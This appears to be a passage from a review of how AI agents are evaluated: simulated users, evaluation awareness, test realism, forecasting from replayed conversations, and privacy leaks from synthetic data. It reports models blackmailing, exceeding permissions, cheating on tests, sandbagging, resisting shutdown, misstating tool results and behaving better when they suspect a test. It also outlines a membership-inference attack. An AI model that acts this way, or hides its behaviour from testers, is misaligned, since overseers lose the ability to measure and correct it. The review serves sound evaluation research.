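In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated user with people. They recruited 451 participants in the United States, gave them the same 165 tasks and collected three conversations per task. They also had 31 language models play the customer. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The models are compared with people on an index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores. The table shows the scores for the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and for people compared with other people.

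| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcomes | How often the agent succeeds, by task difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
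| Ratings | Answers to a survey after the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The first four parts rest on counts of words and patterns. If a habit has frequency *M* in the model's messages and *H* in people's, the similarity is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's messages, which gives a score of 7. The outcome and rating scores start at 100 and fall as the average gap between simulated and human results grows.

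Because the six parts count equally, a simulated user can lose many points for thanking the agent too often, which is harmless. Giving information too early is more serious, because it does part of the agent's work. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered in fragments, wasn't sure which order it was and needed eight turns. GPT-4o finished the same task in three. Simulated users were also too cooperative when the agent made a mistake. One person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

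The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Chance alone would move the human figure by only about four points either way, but 77.8% is the highest of many results and not typical. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than with actual people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions, not to greater realism.

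Simulated users also rated the agent more generously than people did in the survey. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's human-likeness were 1.11 points higher on a three-step scale, although its ratings of task completion were slightly lower. The database check also agreed poorly with people's judgments. People considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of these disagreements don't mean the check was wrong, since a customer may be satisfied with a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

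A stronger model isn't reliably a better simulated user. The researchers compared the index with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, and found that scores clearly improved with capability only in OpenAI's GPT series. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in the study and may do better, but their general ability isn't evidence that they do.

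The human data has weaknesses too. The participants were playing a role and had no money at stake. GPT-5 screened their conversations for quality, and in a check of 51 it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject people who were terse or erratic, the index understates the true gap.

### When errors cancel

A simulated user can be wrong about every kind of task and still give the right average. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that half of a test's tasks are hard and half are moderate:

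| | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 20% | 35% | −15 points |
| Moderate tasks | 80% | 65% | +15 points |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average is correct only because the test has equal numbers of each kind of problem. If 80% of customers bring moderate problems, the simulated results predict 68% success, but the true rate is 59%. Averaging the errors without their signs gives 15 points, which reveals the inaccuracy.

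*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate with simulated users was too low on some tasks and too high on others, compared with its success rate with people. The study used 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and also played the simulated user. Overall success was 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with the US participants, but the gaps were larger at some levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The average size of the error was 15.1 percentage points.

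Part of this may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They called a task hardest if the agent failed in all five simulated runs, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Some of the hardest tasks were therefore probably easier than they looked, even with simulated users. The sorting can't readily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because tasks near the middle of the scale don't tend strongly to look easier than they are. But with three tasks per level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

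The errors were also larger for some groups of people. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Average size of the simulation's error (points) | Agent's success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the American dialects is less likely to be. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Everyone in the first group was White and everyone in the second was Black, so the study can't separate the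 effect of dialect from that of race. Either way, a company that tested only with simulated users would not have known that its agent served one group worse.

Simulated users can also mislead developers about what needs fixing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was to blame for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people. With people, 62% of failures began with the user, who might have misunderstood the task or done only part of it. A developer who read only the simulated failures would work on the agent's use of its tools and neglect its handling of confused customers.

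The model used to simulate the user also affects the agent's score. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if both agents were tested with the same simulated user.

### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers who have language models answer opinion surveys face similar problems. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) reviews 27 reports that compare models' answers with people's. Models can approximate some overall results, such as the share of a population that supports a policy, but even these approximations vary in accuracy. In one comparison of nearly 300 questions, the average error was about 12 percentage points.

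Relationships within the data are less reliable than averages. In a study of American political attitudes, the averages were fairly close, but 48% of the regression coefficients, which describe how one answer varies with another characteristic, differed significantly from those in the human data. Differences between groups can also disappear. If 30% of one group and 70% of an equally large group support a policy, a model that gives 50% for both matches the overall average but misses the disagreement. In experiments, models often predict which message will persuade people more but overestimate the difference.

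Collecting more simulated answers doesn't correct a model's bias. Suppose 45% of people would say yes and the model says yes 50% of the time. A standard 95% interval from 100 simulated answers contains the true figure 81% of the time, but one from 1,000 answers contains it only 11% of the time, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. Researchers can use a random sample of people to estimate the model's error and adjust an average with the statistical corrections for machine-made labels. The simulated answers may still add little. For one question about diet, using them with a well-tuned correction improved the estimate about as much as surveying 14% more people. Adjusting an average also doesn't correct the individual simulated answers, so researchers need to check differences between groups separately.

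### Attempts to narrow the gap

Telling the model to act more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite and held back more information, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite, errors shrank for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but grew for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. One prompt is unlikely to suit everyone, because people differ from one another.

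Another approach gives the model a description of a particular person. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and then had a model repeat each person's tasks using a profile of their habits and personality. The simulated shoppers took about as many turns as the people and usually agreed with them on whether to buy. The agreement on buying is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tasks told shoppers to put a suitable product in the cart. The person and their simulated counterpart chose the same product in only about 2% of pairs. The simulated shoppers gave similar feedback on the assistant's design, and their ratings matched people's on objective points such as whether its replies were relevant.

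Profiles drawn from real conversations seem more promising. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, by a separate team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), used 351 sessions in which people had worked with agents on their own projects, such as apps and designs. A model read each session and wrote a profile of the person's goals, requirements and manner. A simulated user then played that person with a new agent. Claude Sonnet 5, as the simulated user, scored 87 out of 100 for matching the behaviour of users as a group and 83 for staying true to each person. But these profiles require real sessions, which a company doesn't have before launch.

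Simulated users also don't guarantee a correct ranking. The researchers ranked nine agents by how satisfied users seemed, once with real users and once with each of six simulated ones. The ranking from the version with Sonnet 5 had a Kendall's tau of 0.44 with the real ranking, which means 26 of the 36 pairs of agents were in the right order. The best of the six, an older design that runs on GPT-5-mini, reached 0.67, or 30 pairs. Some simulated users were too easily pleased. One asked two agents for a logo and banner. It called both results "perfect", although one agent sent image files and the other sent only written prompts for making images.

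The third approach is to train a model for the role. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user trained on human conversations and on 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents that practised with it did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. This is good evidence that the training carries over to other simulations, but the agents were not tested with people. In the comparison by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, MIMESIS had the lowest overall score of the six, perhaps partly because it received less information about each user than the profile-based versions did.

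Progress is also hard to measure. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work, forgetting requirements or favouring one agent. The behavioural part of the index from the τ-bench study detected none of them. It compares overall habits, which a simulated user can get right while pursuing the wrong goal. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults.

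### What simulation can settle

Simulated users are still useful. In 2024 GPT-4 could play a τ-bench customer for about $0.23 per task. The people in the four-country study needed roughly ten minutes per task. A developer can run the same simulated customers against every new version overnight, repeat each conversation and compare dozens of designs. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers make mistakes too, and that an agent should cope with a customer who reasons badly, real or simulated.

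As with synthetic questions, the help-desk company can use simulated users to find faults and discard clearly weaker versions, but it needs people to choose between the best two. For this step, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and both easy and hard cases, and checking whether the ranking stays the same. The company also needs people before it can say how often customers get what they came for, whether they would use the assistant again, or whether it works equally well for speakers of different dialects. To answer the last question, it has to recruit enough speakers of each dialect.

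The human test must be large enough to detect a difference between the two versions. If each version has 200 separate conversations and succeeds in about 64% of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points. To detect a five-point difference, the company would need at least 700 conversations per version, and more to detect it reliably.

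## Do models recognise synthetic tests, and do the results predict real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters most in safety tests, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Anthropic ran into this problem in October 2025 with Claude Haiku 4.5. In one set of tests, the model had chances to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes, and it often remarked that the scenarios were tests. Anthropic left out the full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (explanation reproduced in Willison, 2025). Anthropic reports that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, remarks on tests significantly more often than its predecessors.

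### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to measure how often a model recognises tests is to search its written reasoning for remarks such as "This appears to be a test." The result is a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Researchers can also ask models whether a transcript came from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that called it a test. The researchers calculated the AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI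 and Google did best in its family.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unasked. That assumes the model answers honestly and the researchers ask the right questions. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Asking afterwards also doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test during the task, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out.

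Researchers can examine the internal activity of open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones. They did so with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models examined. But the classifiers may be detecting an exam-like format rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested.

### How recognition distorts a score

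Suppose the help-desk assistant hides a mistaken refund in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of test conversations, the company will measure a rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If it wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real chats, the rate with customers is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%

The test understates the problem by a factor of five.

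It is less clear whether current models behave like this. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused 63.3% of the time when they spontaneously mentioned a test and 36.3% of the time when they didn't. An alarming request could cause both the suspicion and the refusal, so this gap doesn't prove that one leads to the other. Experiments that alter a model's internal signals that it is being tested are better evidence. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which such changes affected how often models complied with harmful requests. The size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

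Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. The gap is the difference in how readily a model complies when it thinks its answers are being observed and when it doesn't. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a test, because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. They add that in a test of ability it may underperform on purpose or cheat.

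A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for models recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Astra may be better behaved, better at recognising the test, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

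### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Some cues that a scenario is a test come from the simulated environment, such as a mock billing tool that returns suspiciously tidy records. Others come from the task. A customer who begs the assistant to cover up a fraud may look like a tester even if the billing tool is realistic, and removing the fraud would change what the test measures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction, which explains much of why attempts to make tests realistic succeed or fail.

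In January 2026 Anthropic updated Petri, its automated auditing tool. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor model's messages before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Anthropic also revised the scenario instructions to add specific names and places and to move opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation, where they were less obvious.

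For Claude models, both changes together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new instructions alone. These are relative reductions, so the combined changes would lower a rate of 40% to about 21%. They cover only awareness that models stated in words. Anthropic had revised the scenarios by studying such remarks and had no firm evidence of how much unspoken recognition fell.

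Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests that some had missed or ignored the subtler opportunities to do so. A more realistic test can find fewer failures because the opportunities to misbehave are subtler.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a product gives its model), tool definitions and code. To measure the effect, they showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one invented and one real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the invented transcript for the real one, so 50% means the judge can't tell them apart.

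In Kissane and colleagues' five scenarios, the target had to fix a program to pass a software test that could not be passed honestly, and the user told it not to change the test. Real material raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly. One possible explanation is that recognising the tests had never been what stopped the model from cheating. But each condition had only 50 audits, too few to rule out a modest change, and the judge still identified about two-thirds of the invented transcripts. The researchers add that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

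Real material had much less effect on a scenario in which the target learns it will soon be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, and the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and also adding the real material raised it to 19.3%.

The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. If target models do the same, recognition distorts such tests less than it seems to, because the models would also suspect a test in real use. Suppose the help-desk assistant suspected a test in 60% of real chats about mistaken refunds, rather than 5%. It would then hide the mistake from 4.6% of customers, which is closer to the measured 1.9%.

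Better-written user messages make tests only a little more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an auditor that could have a second model, which had seen many real prompts, write the user's messages. The win rate for opening messages rose from 23% to 47%, close to chance, but whole conversations were no more convincing. The judge flagged unrealistic users less often (in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%) but still flagged the harmful subject matter and the neat plots; real people in a crisis seldom test an AI's reasoning one step at a time.

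The most convincing simulation in this group comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the workings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, inside Petri. They summarised tasks that the institute's staff had given to Claude Code and ran them again in the simulation. When models had to pick the test from a pair of transcripts, most did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time.

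That result applies to ordinary coding tasks. In scenarios that gave models a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could still tell test from deployment, often because the stakes were high. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models tested, but they acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when confident it wouldn't be caught.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, avoids inventing the user at all. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

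1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the old model's answer and everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated search through the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a judge, GPT-5 Thinking, label each answer for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of answers with a given label is the forecast for that behaviour.
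5. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The help-desk company could do this with last month's chats. The customer's words would be real, and only the final answer would be new.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, fabricated facts and false claims about what a tool had returned. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before release. It later improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

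### How accurate the forecasts were

The team compared the simulation with "challenging prompts", real prompts that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

This result is promising, but the sample is small, and only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Three of the six misses by challenging prompts concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the method predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the score was 20 of 27 against 16 of 27. This larger set is closer to real use of the forecasts, because a developer can't know before release which behaviours will change by 1.5 times.

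Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
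|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For the last three, the company would have made a better forecast by assuming no change. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption on only 11, and its average score on the preregistered measure was no better. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those.

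The simulation also came closer to real use than challenging prompts did on six of nine types of disallowed content. Its advantage was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made their method look worse, which is some reason to trust the reporting.

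The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and model were the same in the original and replayed conversations, so any large gap had to come from the simulation itself. The simulation accounted for most of the biggest errors, and without its effect the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a difference between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

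Calculator hacking is also the only new behaviour the method has found. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have caught it before that model's release. Because the behaviour was fairly common, this is weak evidence that the search would catch a rarer one.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that sexual content violating its policy would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. When the company replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error fell to a factor of 1.2. But it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. For those forecasts, it lost one of the method's main attractions, the chance to compare them with outcomes.

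### Recognition in replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues measured test recognition by having GPT-5.2 write answers and, in separate calls, judge whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee its work.

| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
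| Transcripts that GPT-5.2 called a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming in its reasoning | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly involved homework or users informally trying out the model.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast a new model continues an older model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that even after they regenerated the last nine messages of a conversation, how test-like it seemed still depended on which company's model had written the original. The 5.1% figure may therefore be too optimistic for an unreleased model, although using an older model's conversations made the forecasts themselves only slightly worse.

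### Simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files may have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses.

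OpenAI gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge then compared a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell the difference would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

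The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. The judge was also GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might notice more. Better evidence comes from GPT-5.4's replay of its own sessions, which produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. The help-desk company should therefore base its mock billing tool on records of what the real tool has returned, including errors and delays.

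### Public conversations as a substitute

Because outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

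This is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old, but does not extend to agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages.

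Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, a fully synthetic test. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge which responses were misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order (ρ = 0.97).

The agreement suggests that invented scenarios can rank models much as ordinary chats do. It is weaker evidence that Petri measures the serious misconduct it is designed to find, because WildChat prompts rarely provoke such behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as hallucination or excessive compliance, may explain both rankings. The judge might also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but that doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

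### The limits of replay

A replay contains only what users have already said, so there is nothing to replay before a first launch. People may also use a more capable model differently, and a new tool or a world event can change what they ask. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, so they suggest using the most recent conversations. The method also regenerates only one answer, so it can't show how a user would react to it. Early experiments with longer replays brought no clear improvement.

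OpenAI also designed the method, chose the behaviours and baselines, supplied the judge and reported the results. Preregistration limits how far a team can fool itself, and the team published an unfavourable result on its main hypothesis. But the conversations are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the central comparison. Some of the judge's labels also depend on the model's written reasoning. If future models reveal less in that reasoning, the judge will miss misbehaviour both before and after release, and the forecasts could look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low.

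The most serious limit is that the method can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations, but it would occur about 100 times in a product that handles a billion messages. A company can tolerate 100 wrong answers about a refund period, but even one set of working instructions for a weapon may be too many.

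Hard synthetic prompts remain necessary for such cases because they separate two quantities that replay measures together:

rate of failure = (how often the situation arises) × (how often the model fails in it)

Suppose one conversation in a million includes a skilled attempt to get another customer's address from the help-desk assistant, and the assistant reveals it in 20% of those attempts. A replay of a million conversations would contain about one such attempt. With 500 independent invented attempts, the company could measure the success rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, provided that they resembled real ones. It could then use its logs to estimate how often people try. Invented prompts can also cover situations that aren't in any log yet, such as the first fraud attempt after the assistant becomes able to issue refunds.

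These severe scenarios are also the easiest for models to recognise as tests. Revealing the address is a real fault even if the assistant suspected a test. But if it refuses all 500 times, the company still doesn't know whether it would refuse a customer it believed to be real.

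## Does synthetic test data protect the people behind the real data?

The answer depends on what the generator saw. When a program invents a birdwatcher called David, no real David stands behind the record, so publishing it can't expose him. The same is true of customers whom a support expert makes up, or whom a model writes from help articles alone. But if the help-desk company trains a generator on last year's chats, or pastes a few of them into its prompt as examples, details from those chats can end up in the test set. (A language model may also repeat personal details from its original training text, but those belong to strangers rather than the company's customers.)

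The finished items look equally fictional either way, so the difference is easy to forget. In a 2025 interview with SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, Bogdan Kulynych of Lausanne University Hospital called the belief that synthetic data automatically protects privacy "a dangerous myth".

### How real details get out

Synthetic data leaks personal information most plainly when it copies real data. A model that sees a real chat in its prompt may reuse the customer's name or order number, and a generator trained for too long may repeat whole records. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025) deliberately overtrained a generator on three datasets. Between 2% and 94% of its synthetic records were exact copies of real ones, compared with at most 0.1% after normal training.

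A generator can also reproduce one rare detail without copying the rest of the record. If only one customer runs a falconry centre, a synthetic chat about a falconry centre's website points to that customer, even if everything else in it is invented.

Membership inference needs no recognisable detail at all. The attacker already knows something about a person and wants to find out whether that person's record was in the original data. This matters when being in the data is itself the secret, as with the patients of an HIV clinic or customers who reported fraud. A common attack has four steps:

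1. The attacker collects records similar to those that the generator learned from.
2. They train many generators of the same type, half on data that includes the person's record and half on data that doesn't.
3. Each generator produces synthetic datasets, and the attacker trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. The attacker applies the classifier to the published dataset.

### Unusual people are easiest to find

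Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, ran this attack on records from Texas hospitals and a US census. From each dataset they picked five people at random and five outliers, such as patients with exceptionally high charges. They trained generators on 1,000 records at a time, with or without the chosen person, and measured how often the attacker guessed correctly. Their measure of protection amounts to

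privacy gain = 2 × (1 − share of correct guesses)

It is 1 if the attacker does no better than tossing a coin and 0 if the attacker is always right.

The randomly chosen people had gains close to 1, but the outliers often did not. With CTGAN, a widely used generator, three of the five hospital outliers had a gain below 0.3, so the attacker was right more than 85% of the time. For one of them, the attacker was almost never wrong. Even a very simple generator, which draws each column independently, left one person in the census data with a gain below 0.32.

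Which outliers were exposed depended on the generator and on the statistics the attacker examined, so a hospital could not have known beforehand whom it was putting at risk. The attacker had 10,000 similar records and knew how the generator worked, and the researchers picked the outliers by hand. The study is therefore good evidence that some people can be exposed, but it doesn't estimate how many.

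### Leaks from synthetic text

Leaks are harder to see in text, such as chats, than in tables. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on excerpts from film reviews or on news articles and had it write new ones. For each dataset they set aside 1,000 texts, called canaries, and put a random half of them into the training data, 12 times each. An attacker who saw only the synthetic texts counted how often one word followed another in them, and guessed that a canary had been in the training data if its word pairs looked unusually likely.

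When the canaries were ordinary reviews and articles, the attack had an AUROC of 0.74 on the reviews and 0.68 on the news, where guessing would give 0.5. An attacker with access to the model's probabilities did much better, at 0.91 and 0.99. Releasing only the text is clearly safer than releasing the model, but it still exposes information about the training data.

Very little of this was copying. In one experiment, about 30 of a canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic reviews when the model had trained on the canary, compared with 28 when it hadn't. Sequences of eight words almost never appeared in either case, so a company that searched its test set for copied sentences would probably have found none.

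The model memorised odder canaries better, but they influenced the synthetic text less, because the model was less likely to produce anything like them when asked for an ordinary review. For nearly random strings, the attack on the synthetic text did no better than guessing. On the reviews, canaries with an ordinary opening and an odd ending were easier to detect (0.76) than canaries that were odd throughout (0.67). Many real complaints probably also open with a routine line and then describe circumstances that nobody else shares.

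These figures come from a deliberately bad case. A real chat usually appears in the training data once, not 12 or 16 times, and few attackers could train comparison models on the rest of the private data, as Meeus and colleagues did.

### A popular measure that misses leaks

Attacks like these can require training hundreds of generators, so many developers use a measure that takes less computation, the distance to the closest record (DCR). For each synthetic record, they measure the distance to the most similar record in the training data. They do the same for real records held out of training. If the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the held-out records are, the dataset passes. Developers often compare the fifth percentile of each set of distances, so that the result depends on the closest matches.

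A leaking dataset can still pass the test. For example, suppose distance is the number of fields in which two records differ, and held-out records usually differ from their closest training record in one field.

| | Age | Sex | Job | Marital status | Country of birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training record A | 60s | Male | Farmer | Divorced | Netherlands |
| Training record B | 30s | Female | Nurse | Married | Germany |
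| Synthetic record | 30s | Female | Nurse | Married | Netherlands |

The synthetic record's closest match is B, at a distance of 1, which is normal for a held-out record. But the synthetic record lists the Netherlands as the country of birth, and this generator can only produce countries it has seen. A, the farmer, is the only person in the training data who was born there. Anyone who knows that he is the only local person from the Netherlands can therefore tell that he was in the data. The distance measure does not detect this because the synthetic record differs from his in four of the five fields.

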